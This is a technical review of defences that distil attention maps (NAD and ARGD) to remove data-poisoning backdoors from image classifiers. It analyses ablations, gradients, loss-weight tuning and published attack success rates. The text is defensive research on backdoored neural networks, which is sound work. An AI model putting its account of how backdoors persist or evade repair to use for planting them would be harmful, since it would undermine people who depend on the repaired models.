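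Li and colleagues found the reverse in an ablation (an experiment that changes one component of a method to see what it contributes). On BadNets, the ASR fell from 100% to 3.81% when the student matched the teacher's attention maps, but only to 98.44% when it matched the raw activations. Accuracy was similar, at 81.85% for attention maps and 82.66% for raw activations.

This gap is far larger than the one in the original work on attention transfer, where Zagoruyko and Komodakis used a WRN-40-1 teacher to train a WRN-16-1 student of the same width. Transferring attention maps reduced the student's error from 8.77% to 8.25%, while transferring full activations reduced it to 8.62%. They had already concluded that maps carry more useful information for transfer, but the difference was only 0.37 percentage points.

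The 98.44% is also much worse than the 17.18% from plain fine-tuning on the same attack. Matching raw activations seems to have prevented training on clean images from removing the backdoor, as it would have done alone.

A plausible reason is that the raw penalty, which applies to every channel and position, leaves the student little room to change. The teacher started as a copy of the student, so their channels correspond, and their activations on clean images are presumably still fairly close. The neurons that respond to the trigger are barely active on clean images in both networks, so they already match and can stay as they are. This student's slightly higher accuracy is consistent with training having changed it less.

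Matching attention maps restricts the student much less than matching each channel would. The student's channels can take any values whose squares add up to the teacher's pattern, and swapping two channels leaves the map unchanged. The classification loss can therefore reorganise the channels while the attention penalty preserves the overall pattern.

The ablation does not establish whether this explanation is right. It covers one attack, apparently in one run, and Li and colleagues do not say whether they chose a new β for the raw activations. A weight suited to normalised maps could be far too strong for another kind of loss, and an excessive weight would produce this sort of anchoring. When Zagoruyko and Komodakis transferred full activations, they normalised them and gradually reduced β during training because this worked better. A fair test for NAD would vary β for both losses and compare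 the best result of each.

### Whether silent neurons receive a gradient

One of the two main reasons Li and colleagues give for the advantage of maps is that the response to a trigger is scattered over many channels, and pooling gathers it into a single measure. They illustrate this with the 64 channels of the last group for one BadNets image, where the corner containing the trigger activates strongly in several channels. This is a good reason to use attention maps to display a backdoor, but a weaker reason to expect that matching them will remove one, since the images used for matching contain no trigger and so produce no trigger response to gather.

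The other part concerns the gradient, which determines how the optimiser changes each weight. Backdoor neurons are hard to repair with clean data because they hardly respond to it. Huo and Wolter describe fine-pruning, an older defence that uses this fact by deleting neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Li and colleagues argue that an attention map includes every neuron in the layer, so backdoor neurons "can receive extra gradient information" even when clean images do not activate them.

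The formula for the map allows a direct check. With the squared-sum operator, the gradient of the penalty at one position in channel i is

∂D/∂Fᵢ = 2Fᵢ × ∂D/∂A

The last factor, the gradient with respect to the map at that position, is the same for all channels. Each channel's gradient is proportional to its own activation, so it is zero when the activation is exactly zero.

The table shows the effect in the 2×2 example, giving the gradient for the student's map and for its two channels. Training would raise activations with negative gradients and lower those with positive gradients.

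| Position | Student's channels | Gradient for the map | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 1, 1 | −0.065 | −0.131 | −0.131 |
| top right | 2, 0 | −0.038 | −0.152 | 0 |
| bottom left | 0, 0 | −0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom right | 1, 3 | +0.028 | +0.057 | +0.170 |

At the bottom left, the teacher's map has a value of 1 and the student's has 0. Both student channels have zero activation there, so the penalty gives them no gradient despite the mismatch. At the bottom right, the channel with an activation of 3 receives three times as much correction as the channel with an activation of 1. A third channel there with an activation of 0.1 would barely change the map, and would receive about one thirtieth as much correction as the channel with an activation of 3.

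So the claim as stated is wrong for neurons that are completely inactive. Matching raw activations works better for them, because the gradient of a squared-difference loss for a channel is twice the gap between student and teacher, whatever the student's own activation. At the bottom left, the second channel is 0 in the student and 1 in the teacher, so raw matching would correct it and map matching would not. If the channel were 0 in both networks, neither method would change it.

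A weaker version of the claim holds. Suppose a backdoor neuron has a small activation of 0.1 on clean images in both the student and the teacher. Raw matching gives it no gradient because the two values agree. Map matching gives it a small gradient whenever the maps differ at that position, even if other channels cause the entire difference. This could fairly be called extra gradient information.

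But the direction of the extra gradient depends on whether the student's map is too strong or too weak at the position as a whole, so every active channel there moves the same way, whether or not it contributes to the backdoor. Where the map is too weak, the penalty would strengthen the backdoor neuron's response. The penalty could still weaken the backdoor on average over many images, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

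Neurons may seldom be exactly silent in practice. Many networks pass each layer through a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero and can leave a neuron at exactly zero over an entire image. But in the usual design of wide residual networks, the output of a residual group has not yet gone through a rectifier, so small positive and negative values are more likely than exact zeros. The weaker version, in which gradients shrink along with the activations, may therefore apply to many channels in WRN-16-1.

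Comparing exponents is a rough test of whether NAD works mainly by sending gradients to weakly active neurons. With p = 1, any channel that is not exactly zero receives the full gradient, however weakly it responds. If the explanation were right, p = 1 should therefore remove backdoors better than p = 2. Li and colleagues got lower ASRs with p = 2, but single runs vary enough that this is only mild evidence against the explanation.

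Weight decay, the other influence on a silent neuron's weights, is too weak to matter here. At the published settings, it shrinks the weights by less than 1% over the whole run, even allowing for momentum.

NAD would therefore have to weaken the backdoor indirectly. A neuron that detects the trigger takes its input from earlier filters, some of which also respond to edges and textures in ordinary images. Training on clean images changes these shared filters, which can disrupt the input the detector depends on, and later layers can change how they use its output. The attention penalty might encourage both effects by forcing broad changes across the network. Li and colleagues did not measure the gradients that reach trigger-sensitive neurons or track how those neurons change during training, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the backdoors most likely to survive NAD are those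 whose detectors stay inactive on clean images and share few filters with the rest of the network.

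## Choosing layers, loss weights and the stopping point

The loss formula does not specify which layers supply the attention maps, which operator pools the activations, the size of β or the number of epochs. β matters most. If it is too large, it ruins the classifier, which tests on clean images will reveal. If it is too small, the backdoor can remain, and those tests will not detect it.

### Which layers to align

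Li and colleagues aligned the attention maps after all three residual groups of WRN-16-1. They did not train students on one group's maps alone, so their results don't show how much each depth contributes. Their pictures of the maps offer only a hint, since they show a single image for each attack. On a triggered image, NAD's effect is clearest in the deepest group, where the response in the trigger's corner nearly disappears. For the Clean-Label attack, plain fine-tuning left much of that response in place, which fits the 75.08% ASR after fine-tuning.

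Huang and colleagues aligned only one deep layer, either the last residual group of ResNet-18 or the second-to-last layer of DenseNet-121. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, their best student had an ASR of 1.20% and an accuracy of 90.47%, so a single deep map can be enough. These results can't be compared directly with those from aligning all three groups, because the network and β also differed from the original ones.

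The two approaches may be more similar in practice than they look. In the formula as published, each group's penalty has the same maximum, so the three depths count about equally. But the published values of β make more sense if the software averages squared differences over the positions in a map. The squared distance between two maps is then multiplied by β divided by the number of positions, so large shallow maps count for much less. The table shows the resulting multipliers for the map sizes of WRN-16-1. The last two columns use the default weights for NAD's three layers from *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* by Wu, Chen and colleagues.

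| Map | Positions | Effective weight if β is 1,000 everywhere | Default β in the benchmark | Effective weight with the default β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 0.98 | 500 | 0.49 |
| 16×16 | 256 | 3.91 | 1,000 | 3.91 |
| 8×8 | 64 | 15.63 | 1,000 | 15.63 |

When β is the same for all three attention maps, the deepest map has 16 times the weight of the shallowest. The benchmark's defaults raise this ratio to 32. With those defaults, if the student's maps were all equally far from the teacher's, the deepest would contribute 78% of the penalty and the shallowest about 2%.

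Weights in the ratio 16:4:1, such as 16,000, 4,000 and 1,000, would restore the balance. This may be worth trying because Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in a digit classifier that appeared to respond to the trigger. But the shallow filters also process every ordinary image, so forcing them to change could reduce accuracy more. Li and colleagues did not vary the weights by layer.

Networks without residual groups need a different choice of layers. In VGG networks, which consist of blocks of convolutions separated by pooling steps, the end of a block is the natural place for a map. Wu and colleagues ran NAD with the same settings on several architectures and found that the results depended on the network. Against BadNets, the ASR after NAD kept rising with the poisoning ratio on DenseNet-161, but rose and then dropped on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large. Some of this difference may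 be due to β, since a weight that suits one network can be wrong for another.

Vision transformers differ even more from the one small residual network used in all the original experiments. They output a list of numbers for each image patch, so the defender would first have to arrange these lists by patch position to get a map. The original experiments don't show which layers or loss weights to use for transformers.

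### The operator and its exponent

Li and colleagues compared four operators on BadNets. Each operator takes either the sum or the mean over the channels, with an exponent p of 1 or 2. The table gives the student's ACC and ASR, in per cent, after each epoch.

| Epoch | Mean, p = 1 | Sum, p = 1 | Mean, p = 2 | Sum, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.72 / 11.81 | 68.81 / 9.38 | 47.52 / 1.98 | 47.25 / 1.36 |
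| 2 | 79.92 / 16.34 | 79.34 / 10.82 | 78.14 / 8.86 | 77.91 / 9.81 |
| 3 | 81.83 / 13.86 | 81.69 / 7.67 | 81.00 / 4.50 | 81.12 / 5.12 |
| 4 | 81.90 / 14.16 | 81.38 / 8.39 | 80.67 / 5.96 | 80.83 / 5.80 |
| 5 | 81.50 / 12.28 | 81.46 / 6.89 | 81.30 / 4.60 | 81.55 / 4.21 |

They recommend the squared sum, which finished with the lowest ASR. But normalisation makes the sum and the mean equivalent, so if the code follows the formula, the two columns for each exponent are effectively repeat runs of the same method.

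The gap between the two runs with p = 1 was 2.4 points after the first epoch and 5.5 after the second, and then stayed between 5 and 6.2 points. The learning rate is highest in the first two epochs, so chance differences in that period, such as the order of the images and the random crops, may determine most of the outcome. The two students finished with almost the same accuracy, 81.50% and 81.46%, so a defender would have no way of knowing which run had gone better.

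The exponent may make a difference, since both runs with p = 2 ended below both runs with p = 1. But if it had no effect, this ordering would still occur one time in six.

Changing p also changes the strength of the penalty. For the two-channel example above, the distance between the maps is 0.518 with p = 1 and 0.873 with p = 2. If the software squares the distances, the penalty is 2.8 times as large with p = 2 for the same activations. In the table, accuracy after one epoch likewise fell further with p = 2, to about 47%, than with p = 1, to 67–69%. If Li and colleagues used the same β throughout, p = 2 may have done better only because it made the penalty stronger, and a larger β with p = 1 might have worked just as well.

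A much higher exponent would probably not help. With p = 4, the distance in the same example is 1.24, close to the maximum of 1.41. The strongest position then dominates each map, and the penalty contains little information about the rest of the image. Wu and colleagues also use p = 2, which is a reasonable default.

### What happens as β rises

Li and colleagues found that a larger β removes more of the backdoor but eventually lowers accuracy. With β at 50,000, their student lost more than 50% of its accuracy. They tested only a coarse range of values and present the results as a rough guide.

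Two later groups searched more finely, to compare their own defences with NAD at its best. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried eight values from 500 to 10,000 on each of four datasets. Huang and colleagues chose a different range for each dataset. Both groups tested BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a 5% clean set. The table gives ACC and ASR in per cent.

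| β | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92.96 / 27.74 | 90.6 / 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 91.87 / 7.92 | 89.7 / 10.0 |
| 1,500 | 90.47 / 1.20 | 88.2 / 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 86.26 / 1.74 | 84.7 / 6.9 |
| 2,500 | 65.26 / 5.81 | 83.1 / 4.5 |
| 5,000 | 19.91 / 0.40 | 32.2 / 2.7 |

The two searches agree well. Up to about 1,500, a larger β lowers ASR but also reduces accuracy by a few points. Beyond that, ASR hardly improves, and by 5,000 the classifier is useless. The ASRs in the last row are low only because a network with 20% accuracy on ten classes recognises very little, including the trigger.

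Copying the teacher too closely seems unlikely to have caused the collapse. The teacher that Huang and colleagues used for BadNets was 90.70% accurate, and the student started from a network with about 95% accuracy. A student whose maps closely matched that teacher's would probably not end at 19.91%.

Unstable training is a more likely cause. The penalty's part of each update is proportional to both β and the learning rate, so raising β tenfold enlarges it as much as raising the learning rate tenfold would. Updates that are too large damage features that training on the 2,500 clean images cannot restore. If this is right, a lower learning rate during distillation would allow a larger β. Neither group reports varying the two together.

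### How far the best value moves

Huang and colleagues picked the β with the largest difference between ACC and ASR. For both sets of results, the table gives the range of best β values by that criterion across the attacks tested.

| Dataset and network | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,000–2,000 | 500–2,000 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | not tested | 500–7,500, with one attack where every value failed |
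| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 8,000–10,000 | 500–2,000 |
| VGGFace2 subset, DenseNet-121 | 30–60 | 500–7,500, all with accuracy below 57% |

The best values of β range from 30 to 10,000. Li and colleagues conclude that NAD works without exhaustive tuning, but both later groups call it sensitive to β, and their results support this.

Map size explains some of the variation if the software averages over positions. The usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 ends in 4×4 maps, while the ImageNet version ends in 7×7 maps, which have about three times as many positions. The same β would therefore be about a third as strong on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues' best values rose by more than a factor of three from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, so map size would account for only part of the increase.

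The two groups disagree even on ImageNet, where both used ResNet-18 and 30 classes. The most obvious difference is the teacher's learning rate. Huang and colleagues used 0.01, which left their Blend teacher accurate but with its backdoor almost intact. Gao and colleagues used 0.1, which in Huang and colleagues' tests removed the teacher's backdoor but greatly reduced its accuracy. Gao and colleagues' Blend student had an ASR of 0.3% and an accuracy of 64.8% at the lowest β. Huang and colleagues' student, which had the more accurate teacher, needed a β of 8,000 to bring ASR below 10%. A defender who changes the teacher therefore has to choose β again.

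On VGGFace2, the disagreement seems to come from the range of β. Huang and colleagues tried values from 10 to 70 and got accuracies of 87.29%, 85.27% and 80.69% against three attacks, with ASRs of about 4–10%. Gao and colleagues started at 500 and report accuracies of 56.1%, 50.8% and 50.4% against the same attacks. They also used a higher learning rate for the teacher on this dataset, but Huang and colleagues found that a rate of 0.1 left teachers with accuracies of about 90%. The most likely explanation is that Gao and colleagues only tried values of β above the useful range, which made NAD's accuracy look more than 30 points lower than it had to be.

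Accuracy also changed erratically with β on VGGFace2. For BadNets, it was 89.79% at a β of 10, 76.62% at 40, 87.29% at 60 and 47.53% at 70. A search that stopped at the first large drop would have missed the best value. The different layer may explain why this dataset needs such small weights, but no experiment separates its effect from that of the change of network. Map size doesn't explain the small weights, because DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 reduce images to grids of similar size.

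The best β can depend on the poisoning ratio, even for one attack on one dataset. Huang and colleagues tested Clean-Label on CIFAR-10 at two ratios and found the more lightly poisoned model harder to repair. At 2.5%, a β of 1,000 gave an ASR of 3.95% and an accuracy of 93.04%. At 0.6%, the same β left an ASR of 33.78%. Doubling β to 2,000 reduced the ASR to 4.39% but lowered accuracy to 85.14%.

### Choosing β without seeing the trigger

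All these best values come from results on triggered test images. Without such images, a defender must choose β from clean accuracy alone.

For this situation, Li and colleagues propose raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level. They argue that this rule is reliable because a larger β always makes the model more robust. On GTSRB, Gao and colleagues found that this was not true for some attacks. The table gives ACC and ASR, in per cent, for three of these attacks.

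| β | BadNets | Blend | Refool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.1 / 0.2 | 96.9 / 99.9 | 97.3 / 93.6 |
| 1,000 | 96.8 / 0 | 96.8 / 99.5 | 97.3 / 72.4 |
| 1,500 | 96.5 / 0 | 96.3 / 99.9 | 97.1 / 47.5 |
| 2,000 | 93.5 / 0 | 96.2 / 99.3 | 95.5 / 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 19.7 / 0 | 96.2 / 99.1 | 93.6 / 3.8 |
| 5,000 | 6.9 / 0 | 93.3 / 62.4 | 7.1 / 0 |
| 7,500 | 5.7 / 1.2 | 55.7 / 1.2 | 4.3 / 0 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 / 0.7 | 10.3 / 0 | 6.6 / 0 |

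Raising β for as long as accuracy stays high works well against Refool, because the backdoor disappears before accuracy falls sharply. Against Blend, the attack success rate stays above 99% up to a β of 2,500 and is still 62.4% at 5,000. It reaches 1.2% only at 7,500, where accuracy has fallen to 55.7%. A β between 5,000 and 7,500 might do better, but none of the tested values removes the backdoor while keeping accuracy high.

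Clean accuracy does not show whether a backdoor remains. At a β of 1,500, the BadNets and Blend students have clean accuracies of 96.5% and 96.3%, but one has no measurable backdoor and the other classifies 99.9% of triggered images as the target label.

The Blend result may have occurred because fine-tuning hardly changed the teacher. The teacher's maps would then be almost the same as the student's from the start, and the penalty would keep the student close to its backdoored state. Raising β would strengthen this effect until the updates became unstable. Gao and colleagues do not report this teacher's ASR, so the explanation is untested.

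The table applies the rule to all six attacks that Gao and colleagues tested. These include WaNet, which bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, and the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image. For each attack, the table shows the ASR at the largest β before accuracy first drops below 85% on CIFAR-10 or 93% on GTSRB.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: β | CIFAR-10: ASR | GTSRB: β | GTSRB: ASR |
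|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1,500 | 4.6% | 2,000 | 0% |
| Blend | 1,500 | 3.4% | 5,000 | 62.4% |
| WaNet | 1,000 | 11.8% | 2,500 | 47.1% |
| Input-aware | 1,000 | 8.3% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Refool | 2,000 | 3.6% | 2,500 | 3.8% |
| Clean-Label | 500 | 9.5% | none | – |

On CIFAR-10, the rule does nearly as well as tuning with the trigger, with an average ASR of 6.9%. On GTSRB, it leaves a strong backdoor in two cases and finds no acceptable β in a third. The Clean-Label student on GTSRB had an accuracy below 6% at every β tested, which a defender would notice. A β below 500 might have prevented this.

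The good results on CIFAR-10 depend on how much accuracy the defender will give up. These networks were about 94% accurate before repair, so a floor of 85% allows a loss of about 9 points. With a floor of 88%, the rule leaves an ASR of 17.2% for Blend, 21.8% for WaNet and 29.7% for the input-aware attack, and no β qualifies for Clean-Label.

ASR doesn't always fall as β rises, either. For WaNet on GTSRB, it rose from 67.8% at β = 500 to 76.1% at β = 1,500. Huang and colleagues saw a smaller increase, from 52.50% to 57.63%, for one version of Clean-Label on CIFAR-10. Run-to-run variation may explain both increases, but it would also affect a defender who can do only a few runs.

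Measuring accuracy requires holding out part of the clean set. If the defender holds out 500 of 2,500 images, the standard error for a network with 90% accuracy is about 1.3 points, and somewhat less when comparing two networks on the same images. This is precise enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not to distinguish two values of β whose accuracies differ by one point.

A defender could also plant a known backdoor in a similar network and tune β on that, but the GTSRB results suggest this would be unreliable. For BadNets, every β up to 2,000 worked and 2,500 destroyed the classifier. For Blend, even 2,500 had almost no effect on the backdoor. No value in the search repaired both networks, so a defender who tuned on the wrong attack would choose a β that fails.

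Wu and colleagues avoid the problem in their benchmark by running NAD with the fixed settings recommended with its published code, rather than tuning it for each attack. They argue that results from an extensive search would be of little use to users, because there is still no rule for choosing the values in practice, and that sensitivity to such settings is part of a method's performance. Fixed settings are closer to the defender's situation than a search guided by ASR, but they can understate what NAD can do, since one β will be far from the best value for some networks.

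A defender who has to search for a loss weight should first try widely spaced values, such as 10, 30, 100 and so on up to 10,000, then search more finely just below the value at which accuracy collapses. The runs are short, so computing time is seldom an obstacle. The search can rule out values that damage the classifier, but it cannot confirm that any remaining value has removed the backdoor.

### When to stop training

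The student's accuracy drops sharply at first and then recovers. With the squared sum on BadNets, it was 47.25% after one epoch, 77.91% after two and 81.12% after three. ASR was lowest after the first epoch, at 1.36%, but the classifier was then too inaccurate to use. ASR rose to 9.81% as accuracy recovered and then settled at around 5%. A defender testing values of β should therefore wait at least three epochs before rejecting one for poor accuracy.

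Training for too long can make the student overfit to the teacher, which still has part of the backdoor. Li and colleagues saw this when they ran NAD for 20 epochs against BadNets and Clean-Label. They recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out clean images has not improved significantly for a few epochs, for example at epoch 5.

Under the published schedule, the learning rate falls so fast that stopping at epoch 5 differs little from finishing all ten epochs. The first four epochs account for 99% of the sum of the learning rates over all ten. By epoch 11, the rate would be too low for the student to change much. Any overfitting late in the 20-epoch run therefore suggests that run used a different schedule, which the paper does not describe.

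Stopping early matters more when the learning rate stays high. Wu and colleagues generally run defences for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that follows a cosine curve and is still half its initial value at epoch 50. With batches of 256 images, this gives about 1,000 updates on a 2,500-image clean set, compared with about 200 in five epochs of the original method. If overfitting to the teacher grows with training, these settings allow much more of it.

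Clean accuracy is also an imperfect guide to when to stop training. It shows when the classifier has recovered, but overfitting to a partly backdoored teacher would mainly raise the attack success rate. Stopping soon after accuracy levels off is a sensible precaution because it gives the student less time to copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor.

Repeating the whole procedure doesn't appear to help. When Li and colleagues applied NAD five times in a row to a BadNets model, ASR did not fall after the first round, and in some rounds it was about 2 points higher. They suggest that repeated distillation makes the network focus on the trigger again. But a 2-point change is well within the variation between single runs, so the experiment supports only the conclusion that more rounds bring no benefit against BadNets. The first round had already reduced ASR to about 5%, leaving little room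 for improvement. Trojan would have been a better test because its ASR was still 19.63% after one round.

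## Aligning the relations between layers

NAD compares each of the student's attention maps only with the teacher's map from the same layer. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) object that this leaves out how a network's maps relate to each other as an image passes from shallow layers to deep ones. They think this limits how much of a backdoor NAD can remove, especially when the clean set is small.

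Attention-relation distillation (ARGD) keeps NAD's fine-tuned teacher and its penalty for mismatched attention maps, and adds two more penalties. One compares the distance between two of the student's maps with the distance between the teacher's maps at the same two layers. The other compares each student map with all of the teacher's maps.

The NAD and ARGD papers use p differently. In NAD's formula, p is the exponent of the attention operator. In ARGD, Xia and colleagues use p to number the layers and call a layer's position in the network its "order", so their "attention features of different orders" are maps from different layers. ARGD's exponent is always 2.

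### What layer-by-layer matching leaves out

To illustrate the objection, suppose a network has a shallow layer and a deep layer, and each normalised map covers only two positions, A and B. The table compares a teacher with two possible students.

| Network | Shallow map (A, B) | Deep map (A, B) | Distance from the teacher, each layer | Distance between the two maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.940, 0.342 | 0.500, 0.866 | – | 0.684 |
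| Student 1 | 0.866, 0.500 | 0.342, 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.684 |
| Student 2 | 0.985, 0.174 | 0.342, 0.940 | 0.174 | 1.000 |

NAD gives both students the same penalty because every map is equally far from its counterpart in the teacher. But in student 2, the response moves from A to B much more sharply between the layers than in the teacher. ARGD gives student 2 an extra penalty for this, based on the squared gap between 1.000 and 0.684, which is about 0.1, and adds nothing to student 1's penalty.

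A student that copied every one of the teacher's attention maps exactly would also reproduce the distances between them, so the extra penalty doesn't add a new target. It matters only while the student's maps still differ from the teacher's, when it is lower for some students than for others whose maps are equally far from the teacher's.

It also misses some errors. Student 1 responds too strongly at B in both layers, but the distance between its maps is still correct. If B were the corner where the attacker puts the trigger, a defender would want to correct this error, and only the original NAD penalty would do so.

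### Building the graph

Xia and colleagues describe the relations as a graph, an idea they adapted from earlier distillation work that built graphs of the relations between training images. In an attention relation graph (ARG), the nodes are one network's attention maps for one image. ARGD builds a graph for the teacher and another for the student from the same clean image:

1. **Nodes.** The nodes are the maps after each residual group, as in NAD, pooled with the squared mean. WRN-16-1 therefore has three nodes.
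2. **Resizing.** The maps differ in size, so before comparing two of them ARGD enlarges the smaller one to the size of the larger.
3. **Edges.** The edge between two nodes is the Euclidean distance between their resized maps. Three nodes have three edges, and a network with four maps would have six.
4. **Embeddings.** ARGD shrinks each map to a fixed size by average pooling, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function. The result is a short list of numbers that summarises the map.
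5. **Relation vector.** For each student node, ARGD computes a score against every teacher node from the two embeddings and another set of weights. A softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

Write Tᵢ for the teacher's map after group i, Sᵢ for the student's, and k for the number of maps. The node loss is the average of NAD's penalties for the layers, D₁ to Dₖ:

L_node = (1/k) Σᵢ Dᵢ

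The edge loss is the average squared difference between corresponding edges. With E_T(i, j) for the teacher's edge between nodes i and j, and E_S(i, j) for the student's,

L_edge = (2 / (k(k − 1))) Σ (E_T(i, j) − E_S(i, j))²

where the sum runs over each pair of layers once. The embedding loss adds up the distances between every teacher map and every student map, after resizing, each multiplied by its entry aᵢⱼ from the relation vectors:

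L_emb = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖ Tᵢ − Sⱼ ‖

The total loss is

L = cross-entropy + L_node + L_edge + L_emb

Xia and colleagues use β for the entries of the relation vector, which are unrelated to the loss weight β in NAD. Their total loss has no loss weights.

Unlike the other two losses, the embedding loss would not be zero for an exact copy of the teacher. In the two-layer example, the copy's shallow map would be at distance 0 from the teacher's shallow map and 0.684 from the teacher's deep map. If the relation vector gave the two teacher maps equal weight, the copy's shallow map would contribute 0.342 to the loss. With 90% of the weight on the matching layer, it would contribute 0.068.

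Training can reduce this loss without changing the student's maps by shifting most of the relation vector's weight to the teacher map that is already closest. If the student starts as a near-copy of the teacher, the closest map will usually be the one from the same layer, and the embedding loss then becomes much like the node loss. Otherwise, the loss can pull a student's map towards the teacher's maps from other layers. Xia and colleagues do not report the learned weights, so it is unclear which happens.

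### The edges for one image

Xia and colleagues illustrate the effect with one image that contains the BadNets trigger. They report the values of two of the three edges for the fine-tuned teacher and for the NAD and ARGD students.

| Edge | Teacher | NAD's student | Squared gap | ARGD's student | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| groups 1 and 2 | 0.890 | 0.984 | 0.0088 | 0.913 | 0.0005 |
| groups 2 and 3 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.0193 | 0.794 | 0.0062 |
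| Sum | | | 0.028 | | 0.007 |

On these two edges, ARGD's student is about four times as close to the teacher as NAD's. The closer match carried over to this image, which has the trigger, even though training used only clean images. This is only one image, however, and the difference in ASR over the whole BadNets test is small, with 2.10% after ARGD and 3.62% after NAD.

Xia and colleagues call these numbers correlations, although they define edges as distances. A value of 0.984 would mean almost identical maps if it were a correlation, but very different ones if it were a distance. The comparison has the same result under either reading. If the numbers are cosines between normalised maps, converting them to distances gives summed squared gaps of about 0.135 for NAD and 0.022 for ARGD.

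Anyone reimplementing the method would also have to decide whether to normalise the maps for the edge and embedding losses, and whether to do so before or after resizing them, because the formulas leave both open. The node loss divides each map by its norm, but the edge and embedding losses, as printed, use the raw maps. Layers with strong activations would then dominate the edges, and averaging over the channels would no longer be equivalent to summing. The published edges look more like distances between normalised maps, which can't exceed 1.414. The order would matter because copying each value of a normalised 8×8 map into four positions to reach 16×16 doubles its norm, and its distance from a normalised 16×16 map could then never be less than 1.

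The edge loss is also small. NAD's student falls short of the teacher by squared gaps that sum to 0.028, which adds about 0.009 to the loss after averaging over three edges. By comparison, the cross-entropy is 0.22 for an image when the student assigns 80% probability to the correct label. With equal weights, the edge loss would hardly influence training, yet Xia and colleagues report a clear effect. Their released code may scale the terms differently from the formula, so a defender should check it before writing a new version.

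### ARGD against NAD on CIFAR-10

Xia and colleagues largely followed Li and colleagues' set-up, using WRN-16-1, a 5% clean set and 10 epochs of training, but they ran all six attacks, including Refool, on CIFAR-10. The table gives ACC and ASR, in per cent, from the conference version of their paper. The preprint gives NAD's ASR on BadNets as 3.29%, but only 3.62% is consistent with the published average.

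| Attack | Before repair: ACC / ASR | NAD: ACC / ASR | ARGD: ACC / ASR | ARGD's advantage in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.08 / 100 | 77.98 / 3.62 | 79.81 / 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Trojan | 80.04 / 99.81 | 77.03 / 2.91 | 79.60 / 1.97 | 0.94 |
| Blend | 82.76 / 79.42 | 79.09 / 2.33 | 80.47 / 0.12 | 2.21 |
| SIG | 82.43 / 99.98 | 79.63 / 11.78 | 80.56 / 1.83 | 9.95 |
| Clean-Label | 82.43 / 45.94 | 79.66 / 9.56 | 80.18 / 5.32 | 4.24 |
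| Refool | 82.22 / 100 | 80.87 / 4.02 | 81.67 / 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Average | 81.66 / 87.53 | 79.04 / 5.70 | 80.38 / 2.41 | 3.29 |

ARGD had lower ASR and higher accuracy than NAD in all six cases. If the methods were equally good, the probability of ARGD having the lower ASR in all six would be 1 in 64. This consistency is better evidence than the size of any single gap. The average DER was 0.919 for ARGD and 0.896 for NAD.

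The paper's abstract reports that ARGD reduces ASR by up to 94.85%. This is a relative reduction on Blend, from 2.33% with NAD to 0.12% with ARGD, or 2.2 points. NAD's result was already close to the ASR of about 2% expected from a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor. ARGD's much lower ASR probably reflects chance in this student's errors, or a tendency to avoid the target class, more than better backdoor removal. The claimed accuracy gain of up to 3.23% is also relative, and amounts to 2.57 points on Trojan.

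The SIG attack accounts for half of ARGD's total advantage over NAD. Without it, the average ASR would be 4.49% for NAD and 2.53% for ARGD. NAD's result for SIG also looks unusually poor. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, SIG is the only attack on which NAD did worse than plain fine-tuning, which left an ASR of 9.12%. Li and colleagues had reduced the ASR to 2.52% using NAD against the same attack on the same architecture.

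*Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (Yue, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which shares four of ARGD's five authors, also tested NAD on WRN-16-1. NAD left an ASR of 6.81% on SIG, about 5 points lower than in the ARGD paper. Yue and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and used a different target label, so the runs are not exact repeats. Still, substituting this result would halve ARGD's advantage over NAD on SIG and reduce its average advantage from 3.3 points to 2.5.

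### Two weak backdoors

Two of the six backdoors did not work well before any repair. The Clean-Label trigger succeeded only 45.94% of the time and the Blend trigger 79.42%. In the original NAD experiments, both succeeded more than 99% of the time.

The poisoning ratio may explain the weak Clean-Label backdoor. Xia and colleagues give it as 20%, but the attack alters only images of the target class, which make up 10% of CIFAR-10. The 20% therefore probably refers to the target class alone, which would mean about 1,000 poisoned images, compared with about 4,000 in the NAD experiments. SIG has the same nominal ratio and still reached 99.98%, so the ratio can't be the only factor. For Blend, Xia and colleagues mixed in the pattern at a strength of 0.2.

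A weak backdoor makes the average ASR after repair harder to interpret, because its ASR is lower to begin with. But it is not necessarily easier to remove completely. Clean-Label, the weakest of the six, had the highest ASR after ARGD. Yue and colleagues planted stronger versions of Clean-Label and Blend, with ASRs of 95.47% and 98.98%, which NAD reduced to 6.99% and 3.84%. They did not run ARGD on these networks, so its performance on strong versions of the two attacks is unknown.

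### Which of the losses helps

Xia and colleagues added the losses one at a time and averaged the results over the six attacks.

| Training | ACC | ASR | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 79.31% | 6.29% | – |
| with the node loss (NAD) | 79.04% | 5.70% | −0.59 |
| with the node and edge losses | 79.88% | 3.03% | −2.67 |
| with all three losses (ARGD) | 80.38% | 2.41% | −0.62 |

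The edge loss accounts for more than two thirds of the total improvement, which supports the objection to matching each layer only with its counterpart. It also produced the largest gain in accuracy, 0.84 points. Plain fine-tuning had already removed most of the backdoor in these networks, so none of the losses could add much.

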